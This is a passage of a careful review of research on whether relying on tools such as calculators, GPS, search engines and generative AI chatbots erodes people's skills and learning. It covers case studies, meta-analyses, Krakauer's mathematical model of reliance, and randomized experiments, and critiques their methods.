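*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) develops this account in a study of an accounting firm. The two papers appear to draw on the same case, so they probably shouldn't count as independent evidence. According to Aalto University's summary of the 2023 paper, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, relying on automation made staff complacent. They became less aware of what the system was doing, less competent at the work and less able to judge the results. When the firm removed the system, it found that employees could no longer perform core accounting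 tasks. The paper itself adds that workers and managers may both fail to notice the erosion.

The case is a good argument that automation can hide a lack of skill. If the software produces correct accounts, an employee who understands them and one who doesn't will hand in the same work. Their manager has no reason to offer training, and the employees may believe they could still do the job without the software.

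The case is weaker evidence that the software caused people to lose skills they once had. Without a test from before the software arrived, it is hard to distinguish employees who had forgotten the work from those who joined later and never learned it. Even a fully skilled team would have struggled for a while if it suddenly had to replace a system that held its records and rules. A single case also cannot show how common the problem is, because firms that switch off software without trouble are less likely to attract researchers.

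The effects may not be permanent. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also studied how the employees and the firm recovered. The early typing experiments suggest that any employees who had once known how to do the work would relearn it faster than newcomers could learn it.

### Calculators

Research on calculators suggests that tools don't always weaken the skills they replace. According to Margondai and colleagues, two meta-analyses, Hembree and Dessart (1986) with 79 studies and Ellington (2003) with 54, found that calculator use improved pupils' problem-solving skills and their operational skills, which are those needed to carry out calculations. Researchers have compared classes with and without calculators many times, so this is better causal evidence than the studies of drivers, pilots or accountants provide.

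That summary needs a qualification, because some tests allowed calculators and others did not. A pupil who gets more answers right with a calculator may be no better at arithmetic without one. Ellington found clear gains when pupils had calculators in both lessons and tests. When pupils had calculators in lessons but not in tests, the results were mixed, but calculator use had not held back their skills.

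Hembree and Dessart found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their paper-and-pencil skills. The exception was the American fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to harm basic skills. This may be because children of that age are still learning written multiplication and division, so a calculator can replace the practice they need most. But since only one grade was affected, the result could also be a quirk of the studies available for that grade.

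The pupils in these studies used calculators alongside ordinary teaching, so they still learned and practised written arithmetic. The studies show that a tool can do a task well without making its users worse at it, provided they keep practising. They do not show what would happen in a school that stopped teaching written arithmetic.

The school studies also mostly concern children who were still learning the skill, so they are evidence about whether a tool keeps people from acquiring it. They don't test whether adults who learned long division at school and have used a calculator ever since forget the method, though research on disuse suggests that this is likely. Few adults would mind forgetting it as long as they could still tell when a calculator's answer was obviously wrong.

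### Does the loss spread to general ability?

Someone could lose the ability to do long division or find their way across a city and still reason and remember as well as before. Dahmani and Bohbot gave their 13 returning drivers standard tests of verbal memory, visual memory and non-verbal reasoning on both occasions, and found no reliable change in their scores after three more years of GPS use. The group was much too small to rule out a modest decline in these wider abilities.

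Some writers argue that heavy use of digital devices damages the mind in general. Spitzer popularised the term "digital dementia" for this idea in 2012. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) gathered 937 papers about possible harms, 584 of which reported data. They deliberately looked only for negative effects and did not assess the quality of each study. As they acknowledge, their collection cannot show whether technology does more harm than good. They also cite Appel and colleagues (2020), who reviewed meta-analyses and found that the overall effects of digital media on cognitive performance were often trivial and that fears of digital dementia were greatly overstated.

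*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies with 411,430 adults, whose average age at the start was about 69. People who used digital technology had lower odds of cognitive impairment than those who did not (odds ratio 0.42, 95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.52). If the technology caused lasting decline, we would expect users to have higher odds.

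An odds ratio of 0.42 means that users' odds of cognitive impairment were 42 per cent of non-users' odds, which is different from having 42 per cent of the risk. If 20 in every 100 non-users have cognitive impairment, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.42 gives odds of 0.105 for users, which is about 9.5 people in 100. In this example, users have about 48 per cent of the risk that non-users have.

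Benge and Scullin also looked at how quickly people declined over time, in studies that lasted about six years on average. The hazard ratio was 0.74 (0.66 to 0.84), so at any given moment the rate of decline was about 26 per cent lower among users. If 20 in 100 non-users declined during a study, about 15 in 100 users would be expected to, a smaller difference than in the first example.

Neither result shows that technology protects the brain. Healthier, richer and better-educated people are more likely to own computers and smartphones and less likely to develop dementia. People whose memory is failing may also find a phone confusing and give it up. Following people over time reduces this second problem but doesn't remove it, since dementia can develop for years before anyone diagnoses it.

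Benge and Scullin (2026) tried to account for such differences. *Does use of digital technologies help or harm*, a short brief on their meta-analysis, lists socioeconomic status, health, social support and signs of cognitive reserve (the brain's capacity to adapt or find other ways of working as people age) among the factors they considered. The association remained after they accounted for demographic, socioeconomic, health and reserve measures, and when they used only the highest-quality studies. This makes it less likely that wealth or education explains the whole result. But studies can adjust only for what they measure, and some people who took up computers at 60 may already have been more curious or mentally sharper in ways that no questionnaire recorded. Benge and Scullin call for more work on the direction of cause and effect.

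Their result also covers technology use in general, which is much broader than offloading. Someone who learns to make video calls, for example, may get mental exercise and more contact with family without handing over any skill. Tools such as phone reminders might also help a person with declining memory keep paying bills and taking medicine on time. Because doctors consider how well people manage daily life when they diagnose dementia, that person might be diagnosed later even if their unaided memory were no better.

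The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against the claim that digital technology commonly causes dementia or broad mental decline in older people, because a large harm would be hard to reconcile with such a strong association in the other direction. People could still lose particular skills, which a general test of memory or reasoning could easily miss. Most of these people also learned to calculate, find their way and remember things before digital devices became common, so the results may not apply to children who have such tools from the start.

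## Does relying on a tool lead to more reliance and lasting loss?

A small loss of skill could grow if using a tool weakens the skill and the weaker skill leads people to use the tool more. Someone who gets slightly worse at mental arithmetic may use a calculator more often, practise less and get worse again. Research on disuse suggests that skills fade without practice. Evidence on whether people then rely on the tool more comes mainly from short experiments with internet searches. Krakauer has combined both steps in a mathematical model, in which a loss can become hard to reverse.

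### Searching leads to more searching

Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017) gave people two sets of trivia questions. For the first set, which had hard questions such as who was king of England during the American Revolution, one group had to answer from memory and another had to look the answers up online. For the second, easier set, everyone could choose whether to use Google. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are* (2016), people who had searched the first time were more likely to search again. Cision's *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*, a press release about the study, adds that they also spent less time trying to remember before they searched. Thirty per cent of them did not try to answer any of the easy questions from memory.

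In one version, the effect persisted even though people had to get up from a sofa and use an old, slow iPod touch to search. People gave more accurate answers when they searched, so searching was a reasonable choice. The second set of questions came soon after the first, so the experiments show that one search makes another more likely in the short term. They don't show that people come to depend on search engines over months or years, or that anyone's memory got worse.

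Bittner and Storm (2021) replicated the result in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, and they call it the internet fixation effect. In psychology, "fixation" means sticking with a familiar approach when another might work as well or better.

Bittner and Storm (2022), in *Investigating the Metacognitive Mechanisms Underlying the Internet Fixation Effect*, found no evidence in four experiments that searching has this effect by making people doubt their own memory. *Online searching can lead to internet fixation without reducing metacognitive confidence* (2026) also reports four experiments, probably the same ones, and its title gives a similar conclusion. People may simply continue what they were doing, while remaining as confident in their memory as before.

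### How confidence guides offloading

That finding is a little surprising, because confidence does affect offloading in other settings. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), people learned pairs of words, some related and some unrelated, and could save up to half of the pairs to a computer. The unrelated pairs were harder to learn. For half of the test questions, people had to recall the missing word unaided. For the other half, they could ask the computer for help, and it showed them the first two letters of the word if they had saved the pair.

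In the first experiment, a right answer earned 20 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for help cost 3. Being right was therefore worth 40 points more than being wrong. If a hint raised the chance of a right answer by *h*, asking for it changed the expected score by

40*h* − 3

so it was worth asking whenever *h* was more than 3/40, or .075. Someone who was sure of the word had nothing to gain from a hint, but someone who only half remembered it usually did.

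People behaved broadly in line with this. They saved more of the difficult pairs, and they were more likely to use the saved information when they were less confident of remembering a word. The results fitted a model in which people expect more benefit from a hint when they think their memory is weaker.

People therefore act on what they *think* they can remember, which may differ from what they can. Those who underrate their memory will ask for help they don't need and miss some practice at recalling, while those who overrate it will go without help they need. So it matters whether using a tool changes how people judge their own knowledge.

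### Do people mistake the internet's knowledge for their own?

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments to test whether looking up answers makes people more confident in what they can explain unaided. Half the participants looked up the answers to questions such as how a zip works, and the other half were given the answers they would have found. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. The searchers rated themselves higher, although both groups had seen the same information. They did so even when their searches turned up nothing useful.

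Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet’s knowledge for their own*, studied factual knowledge in eight experiments with 1,917 people. Some answered ten general knowledge questions with Google and others without it. Google users got more answers right, but they also became more confident in their own memory and predicted higher scores on a second test without Google. In one experiment they then took that test and did no better than people who had not used Google, according to Sanchez (2022) in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*.

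Google's speed seems to be part of the reason for the extra confidence. It often supplies an answer before people have finished trying to remember it, so they may not notice that they didn't know. The extra confidence disappeared when Ward delayed the search results by 25 seconds, and people were also less confident when they had to write down their own answer before searching. Using Google made no difference to people's ratings after easy questions, perhaps because they already knew most of the answers.

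Some people also forgot that they had searched. Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are* describes a study in which participants answered 50 questions and later had to say where each answer had come from. Google users were more likely than Wikipedia users to attribute answers they had found online to their own memory. The text around an answer on a Wikipedia page may remind people that they read it somewhere.

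Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the effect on explanations in four experiments. Pictures on the web pages did not account for it, though seeing a list of search results first might. Bittner and Storm (2021) replicated the carry-over of searching but found no conclusive evidence that searching changed people's judgements of what they knew. In another experiment, with 184 people, internet users overestimated their performance on the questions they were working on, but not on an unrelated set afterwards. This casts doubt on Fisher's finding that the inflation spreads to new topics, while the carry-over of searching looks more dependable.

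Lew and Flanagin (2024) propose that the cause is a "feeling of knowing", the sense that one knows something but can't recall it at the moment. In their two studies, searching strengthened this feeling, and people who felt it more strongly rated their memory higher and expected to do better in future.

The most recent of these studies is weaker than its summary suggests. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access*, measured cognitive self-esteem, or people's ratings of their own ability to think, remember and find information. The 164 students received a general knowledge question without search tools, received it again a few days later with them, and then repeated the process with a second question. Akgun and Toker conclude that access to search tools raised the students' ratings, especially among those who had rated themselves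 low. But whenever the students could search, they had already seen the question, so familiarity might have raised their ratings. Part of the scale also measures how well people think they can find information, and people who can use Google are right to rate themselves higher on that.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether ratings rose or fell with access. Its summary and its description of the average scores report a rise, but its account of the statistical model reports a fall. The published slope also indicates a fall, because it is positive (0.27) and the model codes sessions without access as 1 and those with access as 0.

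Even if the inflated confidence is real, it would not obviously lead to more reliance. Going by Hu and colleagues' results, people who are more confident in their memory should offload less. Inflated confidence could still do harm by hiding a loss, since people who believe they know something have little reason to practise it. The accounting staff who lost their software may have been in that position for years.

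### A model of competence and reliance

Krakauer's model leaves confidence out and describes how skill and reliance change together. It uses these quantities, some of which he writes with Greek letters:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c* | Competence, or how well the person does the task without the tool, from 0 to 1 |
| *x* | Reliance, or the share of the task's steps that the person hands to the tool |
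| *T* | Transparency, or the share of the tool's working that a user can reconstruct in their head |
| *r* | How quickly doing the steps oneself builds competence |
| *m* | How quickly handing steps over erodes competence |
| *a* | How available the tool is, from 0 to 1 |

A map has high transparency because its user can see how the streets fit together and eventually picture them without it. Satellite navigation has low transparency because it gives instructions without showing how it chose the route. Krakauer puts the map at .93 and satellite navigation at .25, but these are his own estimates.

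Competence changes according to

rate of change of *c* = *r*(1 − *x*)(*T* − *c*) − *m* *x* *c*

The first term on the right-hand side is learning. The person does a share 1 − *x* of the steps, and learning slows as competence approaches the ceiling *T*. The second term is loss, which increases with the share of steps the person hands over and with how much skill they have.

If *x* stays constant, competence settles where learning and loss balance:

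*r*(1 − *x*)(*T* − *c*) = *m* *x* *c*

Multiplying out the left-hand side and collecting the terms in *c* gives

*r*(1 − *x*)*T* = *c*[*r*(1 − *x*) + *m* *x*]

and so the resting level is

*c* = *r*(1 − *x*)*T* / (*r*(1 − *x*) + *m* *x*)

If people learn and lose skill at the same rate (*r* = *m*), the formula simplifies to *c* = (1 − *x*)*T*. Someone who hands 80 per cent of the steps to a fully transparent tool settles at *c* = .20 × 1 = .20. With an opaque tool with a transparency of .3, they settle at .20 × .3 = .06.

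| Share of steps offloaded | Competence with a transparent tool (*T* = 1) | Competence with an opaque tool (*T* = .3) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | .80 | .24 |
| 50% | .50 | .15 |
| 80% | .20 | .06 |

These values are illustrative. They follow from the chosen *r*, *m* and *T*, not from measurements of people.

The equation also makes the questionable assumption that competence settles at *T* when *x* is 0. A driver who ignored an opaque satellite navigator and found every route alone would end up with a competence of .3, however good they had been before. Real drivers can learn routes by driving them. Krakauer says that the model covers only people who always work with tools, and his calculations never start anyone above *T*. His conclusion that an opaque tool erodes even an expert's skill follows largely from this ceiling on competence.

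### Why a loss might not reverse

So far, nothing in the model traps anyone. If the person using the transparent tool cuts their offloading from 80 to 20 per cent, their competence climbs from .20 back to .80. The trap appears when reliance responds to competence, which Krakauer describes with a second equation:

rate of change of *x* = *b* *a* *S*(1 − *x*) − (*g*(1 − *a*) + *e*)*x*

*S* is close to 1 when competence is well below .5 and close to 0 when competence is well above it. The first part describes people handing over more steps, at a rate set by *b*, when the tool is available and their competence is low. The second describes them giving the tool up when they can't get it, at a rate set by *g*, and sometimes even when they can, at a rate set by *e*.

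People with high competence seldom feel tempted to offload, so they keep practising and stay competent, while people with low competence offload most steps, get little practice and stay where they are. With Krakauer's chosen values and a tool availability of .6, competence can settle at three levels. He gives these levels, and the shares offloaded follow from his equations.

| Competence | Share of steps offloaded | After a small disturbance |
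|---|---|---|
| .99 | 1% | Returns to .99 |
| .67 | 29% | Moves away, towards .99 or .19 |
| .19 | 78% | Returns to .19 |

Only the highest and lowest levels are stable, so two people with the same access to the same tool can end up at very different levels, depending on how much each had learned before getting it.

In the equations, raising availability from .6 to .95 removes the high level, so a trained user's competence falls from .99 to about .04. Returning availability to .6 brings competence back only to .19, because the person is still well below the switch and still offloads most steps. Availability has to drop below about .38 before competence climbs back to nearly 1. Mathematicians call this hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on past conditions as well as present ones.

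In Krakauer's calculations, competence can settle at a low level only when availability is above about .38, and at a high level only when availability is below about .87. A beginner starts near zero, so their competence collapses once availability passes .38, while a trained user stays at the high level until availability passes .87.

Both thresholds depend on chosen parameters, which assume a fully transparent tool, skill loss slightly faster than learning (*m* = 1.2 and *r* = 1), and particular values for the switch and the other constants. Availability has no unit, so .38 does not mean 38 per cent of the day or of a person's tasks.

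Whether there are two stable levels also depends on these choices. Krakauer gives the switch a steepness of 12, so reliance rises sharply as competence falls past .5. If the steepness is 2 and everything else stays the same, an availability of .6 produces only one stable level, at about .27. Users would still lose skill, but everyone with the same access would end up at that level, whatever they had learned first. The lasting trap therefore requires people's reliance to rise abruptly as they lose skill, and nobody has shown that it does.

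### Which parts of the model have support?

Krakauer rates the evidence as strong both that skills fade with disuse and that people offload more when their competence is low. He also cites research in which airline pilots' hand-flying depended much more on recent practice than on total experience, which fits the idea that doing the steps oneself maintains competence. The calculator studies fit this idea too, since pupils who kept doing written arithmetic in lessons mostly kept their skills.

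But evidence for each part does not show that the parts combine into a trap. Krakauer acknowledges that only correlational evidence supports the two stable states. His main example is a suggested cycle in which pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence, prefer the automation and get even less practice. The pilots in that cycle respond to their confidence, whereas people in the equations respond to their actual competence. If a tool leaves people overconfident, they may not react to a loss of skill until they have to work without the tool.

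The carry-over of searching is also weaker support than it looks, though Krakauer cites it as strong experimental evidence that reliance leads to more reliance. People in those experiments searched more within a single session but showed no sign of having lost any skill. That suggests a habit, which the equations do not include. In the model, reliance grows because competence has fallen.

His evidence for the thresholds is even weaker. He treats habitual GPS users and automation-dependent pilots as examples of the untrained user who collapses early. But airline pilots are highly trained, and those Casner and colleagues tested in a simulator still flew reasonably well by hand. The link between GPS use and navigation ability is also too weak and uncertain to show where a threshold lies.

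Former experts may escape the low level more easily than the model implies. The equations don't include past skill, so a lapsed expert and a beginner who both have a competence of .19 and offload equally have the same prospects. The quick relearning in the early typing experiments suggests that the expert would recover sooner. Krakauer himself distinguishes lost skill from skill that is only hard to reach, but the model uses a single number for both.

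### An experiment that could test it

Krakauer proposes making a tool more available and then less available to the same people. For example, researchers could teach people to find their way around a virtual city, offer them a route guide on 20 per cent of trips, raise that to 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent, and then lower it again in steps. At each level, they would record how often people used the guide when it was available and test how well they navigated without it.

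If the model is right, people who did well on unaided tests at 60 per cent on the way up should do much worse at 60 per cent on the way down. If skill depends only on how much practice people currently get, the two scores should eventually match. Slow recovery could be mistaken for lasting loss, so the researchers would have to hold each level until scores stopped changing, which might take months. The unaided tests would have to be short, because they give people practice. A comparison group that stayed at 60 per cent throughout would show how much scores drifted through boredom or repeated testing.

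A second experiment could test Krakauer's prediction about the order of learning. One randomly chosen group would learn the city before getting the guide, and another would have the guide from the start and get the same lessons later. Both groups would then have equal access to the guide for a long time. Under the model, the first group would stay competent and the second would stay dependent if availability was between the two thresholds and the guide was transparent enough.

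The researchers would need to look at individual scores as well as averages. Krakauer notes that chance variation can move a real person from one stable state to the other, so some people in each group might switch. Two stable states would still tend to produce a cluster of good navigators and a cluster of bad ones, with few people in between. If most people instead ended up in the middle, with a little less skill for each extra trip they left to the guide, that would be evidence of a gradual loss without a tipping point.

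## Do people learn less when generative AI does the work?

An experiment that could detect a lasting trap would take months. Most experiments on generative AI last an hour or two and test the simpler question of whether people learn less from a task when an AI does part of it. Researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without an AI assistant, then test everyone without it. Random assignment makes these experiments better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons of heavy and light GPS users.

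Most people in these experiments were learning something new or brushing up on something they had half forgotten. If those who had access to the AI then do worse without it, it is probably because they learned less. Few of the experiments could detect whether people had lost a skill they already had.

### High-school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports one of the largest of these experiments. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum.

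In each session, a teacher went over a topic on the board, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one from the practice set. The groups differed only in how they practised. Some classes used their books and notes. Others had an open chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which usually gave an answer when asked. The rest had a guided tutor built on the same model, with the teachers' solutions, lists of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

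| How pupils practised | Practice score | Exam score, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

(The scores for the two AI groups are the control group's average plus the effect that Bastani and colleagues estimated.)

Pupils with the open chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group in practice and 17 per cent lower on the exam. Both percentages are relative to the control group's low scores. The exam loss was 5.4 points out of 100, about 0.2 of the control group's standard deviation of 27.7 points, which is small but statistically significant. Pupils with the guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher than the control group in practice and almost the same on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both AI groups were far ahead.

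Bastani and colleagues asked the open chatbot, which used GPT-4, for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Current models would do far better. The chatbot's mistakes could have misled pupils, but pupils who had used it did not do significantly worse on an exam problem when the chatbot had often used a faulty method on the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that most of these pupils copied answers without taking in the method. The pupils' messages support this, since most often they just asked for the answer.

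Pupils who used the open chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the guided tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. Some studies of internet searching found similar overconfidence.

The chatbot group probably cared about the exam, because practice and exam scores both counted towards pupils' grades. The laptops are not a good explanation either, because pupils with the guided tutor used them too. But the exam came straight after the practice, so the result shows how much pupils learned from one practice period and is little evidence of what they knew at the end of the year.

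### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 software developers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write all the code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it.

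*When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of this research by Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), reports that the AI group averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group about 67 per cent. Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than the review's 17, and as an effect size of *d* = 0.74. With 26 people in each group, the standard formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for *d* of roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true loss could be slight or very large.

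The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI made more errors while working and had to fix them on their own, which gave them practice that the AI group missed. We would expect this result if using AI kept developers from learning skills they would otherwise have gained.

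Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns of use. Twelve relied on the assistant to write or debug their code, and they averaged about 33 per cent on the quiz, weighted by the size of each pattern. The other twelve asked about concepts or for explanations of the code, and averaged about 69 per cent, much the same as people who had no AI. The second twelve might have scored higher anyway, because a developer who already half understands a problem can ask a better question about it. We therefore can't conclude from these scores that asking for explanations removes the harm.

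Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* questions whether the paper proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers had concluded. The paper doesn't prove this, because the quiz covered one library, Trio, that people had first used less than an hour earlier. A developer with a low score had not yet learned Trio, but could presumably have learned it the next day.

### When the assistant disappears

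*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. The researchers counted the problems people solved alone and, as a measure of giving up, the problems they skipped.

In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, from 5/6 − 1/3 up to calculations with three steps. Some had a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar. Liu and colleagues had given it each problem and its solution in advance, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. People earned the same amount however many problems they solved, and they could skip any problem without penalty.

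| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Difference (*d*) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

(All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment.)

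The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable because of how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could meet the second requirement by copying. As a result, the AI group lost 6 of its 191 members (3 per cent), while the control group lost 43 of 163 (26 per cent), probably including many of its weakest.

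A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that nobody who was left out would have solved any of the final problems. Putting them back gives averages of

control group: .74 × 120 / 163 = .54

AI group: .57 × 185 / 191 = .55

and the gap disappears. The assumption is extreme, since some of these people would surely have solved something, but it means that the first experiment cannot show how large the loss was, or even that there was one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may have inflated the gap.

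Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to fix the problem. Everyone first solved three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those scores to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded similar shares of the two groups, 12 and 13 per cent. The control group also had a sidebar, containing worked examples, which disappeared before the final problems, as the AI did.

The loss shrank to six points, or less than a fifth of a problem per person on a three-problem test. One of the three problems was identical to a practice problem. People in the control group had already tried it, and had seen the solution if they got it wrong, so some of the remaining gap could be memory for that one item. The second experiment is still the paper's best evidence that the loss is real, because it was the largest and had the fairest comparison, and it suggests that the loss is small.

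Afterwards, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. These people solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints and 77 per cent for the control group. They also skipped more problems than either of those groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harm falls mainly on people who ask for answers.

That may be right, but people chose how to use the AI, and the choice probably reflects differences between them. The clearest evidence is that the 37 people who said they had not used it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, even though they had practised alone, as the control group did. The AI is unlikely to have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. By the same reasoning, the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined.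 The pretest showed no significant difference between the groups, but its three easy problems measure ability only roughly and determination hardly at all.

People who asked for answers also scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the pretest. The final problems were harder, so the drop doesn't show that they lost any skill.

In the third experiment, people read pairs of short texts and answered questions in the style of the SAT, an American college admissions test. One group answered five questions with the AI and the other without it, and then both answered three alone. The AI group did 13 points worse on those three. Five questions seem too few to teach an adult much about reading, so reduced effort is a more plausible explanation for a gap of this size than forgone learning. Liu and colleagues treated an answer given in under five seconds as a skip, and the AI group skipped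 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 1 per cent for the control group.

Skipping can't explain the whole gap. Among the questions that people attempted, the AI group answered about .76 / .92, or 83 per cent, correctly, and the control group about .89 / .99, or 90 per cent. The same calculation for the second fractions experiment gives 79 per cent for the AI group and 83 per cent for the control group. These remaining gaps could also come from reduced effort, since people who attempt a question may still read it carelessly.

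All three experiments relied on people's word that they would not use other help. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Some participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments may have done the same, and it is hard to say which way this would shift the results.

### Tests after a delay

Bastani and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Liu and colleagues tested people soon after they had used the AI. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the impairment would persist for hours or days. Barcaui (2025) examined longer retention in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, a randomized trial with undergraduates. Liu and colleagues summarise the result as a lasting drop in performance after coursework done with AI. If performance is still lower well after people stop using the AI, surprise at losing it cannot be the main reason.

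*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) is probably the most widely reported study in this area. Over several sessions, researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Signals from different parts of the brain were most closely coordinated in people who wrote without a tool, and least in those who used ChatGPT. Many ChatGPT users also couldn't quote accurately from an essay they had just written.

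Weaker coordination during a task shows that people were working differently, and perhaps less hard, while ChatGPT did some of the writing, but it doesn't show damage. The more relevant evidence comes from a final session in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written alone used it. Only 18 people took part, split between these two groups. Those who gave up ChatGPT had also had less practice writing unaided during the study than the group that had always written alone, so lower activity could reflect unfamiliarity with the task. Liu and colleagues count the study among those with only small samples.

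The finding about quotation is a clear case of item forgetting. It is unsurprising, because people had not written all of the sentences themselves. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of classroom research, also reports that people who depend too much on chatbots and engage too little may form weaker memories.

The results of one delayed test suggest the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and about 70 per cent of those students did so, nearly always with ChatGPT. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, the students returned for a longer test and a second essay,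 again without help. They had not been told to expect more tests.

On the immediate test, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's average of 56.3 per cent (*d* = 0.28). A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the control group's 50.0 per cent (*d* = 0.21). Independent graders and an AI model also rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher.

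The immediate gain may be overestimated, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during that test. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted breaking them, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but neither gain in that session quite reached statistical significance (*p* = .068 for the test and .083 for the essay). The test result implies a confidence interval from about −0.3 to 8 points, which is consistent with no gain or a sizeable one, but with hardly any loss.

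Several differences could explain why using AI did not reduce these students' learning as it did the Turkish pupils'. The students had to learn facts and ideas, which an AI can explain, while the pupils had to learn a procedure, which people mostly learn by doing it. Students at Middlebury most often asked the AI to explain concepts. They spent slightly less of their time writing and slightly more reading and searching. They also knew a test was coming and earned lottery tickets for correct answers.

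Contractor and Reyes classified 9 per cent of the AI users as having the AI do the work for them. These students' essays in the first session were rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, writing alone, they had no advantage (−0.14). This comparison must rest on fewer than ten students, and nobody assigned them to work that way.

### Courses and tutors

Experiments in real courses also give mixed results. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 75 students in a course on mathematical proof got early access to an AI support system and 78 got it later. During the early period, the early-access group scored 2.56 points higher on homework, after adjustment for their earlier homework. On the midterm exam, taken without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the later group averaged 71.5, which was not a significant difference. The homework scores alone would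 have given a false impression of progress, but the exam did not show that the early-access group had learned less either.

Riva and colleagues describe a similar result from a randomized study of 117 university students. ChatGPT improved the essays of the students who used it, but they gained about as much knowledge as students with other kinds of support and were about as able to apply it elsewhere.

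AI systems designed for teaching have often done better. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks afterwards and the others 11.39, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31 per cent of the pupils who took the first test did not take the second (33 per cent of the control group and 28 per cent of the Medly group). Unequal dropout can badly distort a comparison, as the first fractions experiment showed, although the imbalance here was much smaller.

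In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topic after help from LearnLM, compared with 60.7 per cent after help from human tutors alone. Both groups had a tutor, so the trial doesn't show how much the pupils would have learned by practising on their own.

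Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This is evidence against the idea that AI generally harms learning. However, many studies in this field test tutors that differ from an ordinary chatbot, for example by withholding answers or adding prompts for reflection. Some also compare the AI with another form of teaching. The average therefore cannot show what happens when a student simply asks a chatbot for the solution.

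It is also unclear how much the results depend on the model. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no reliable difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, but both models are now old. A more capable model could give better explanations, but it could also do a whole assignment that GPT-4 would have done badly.

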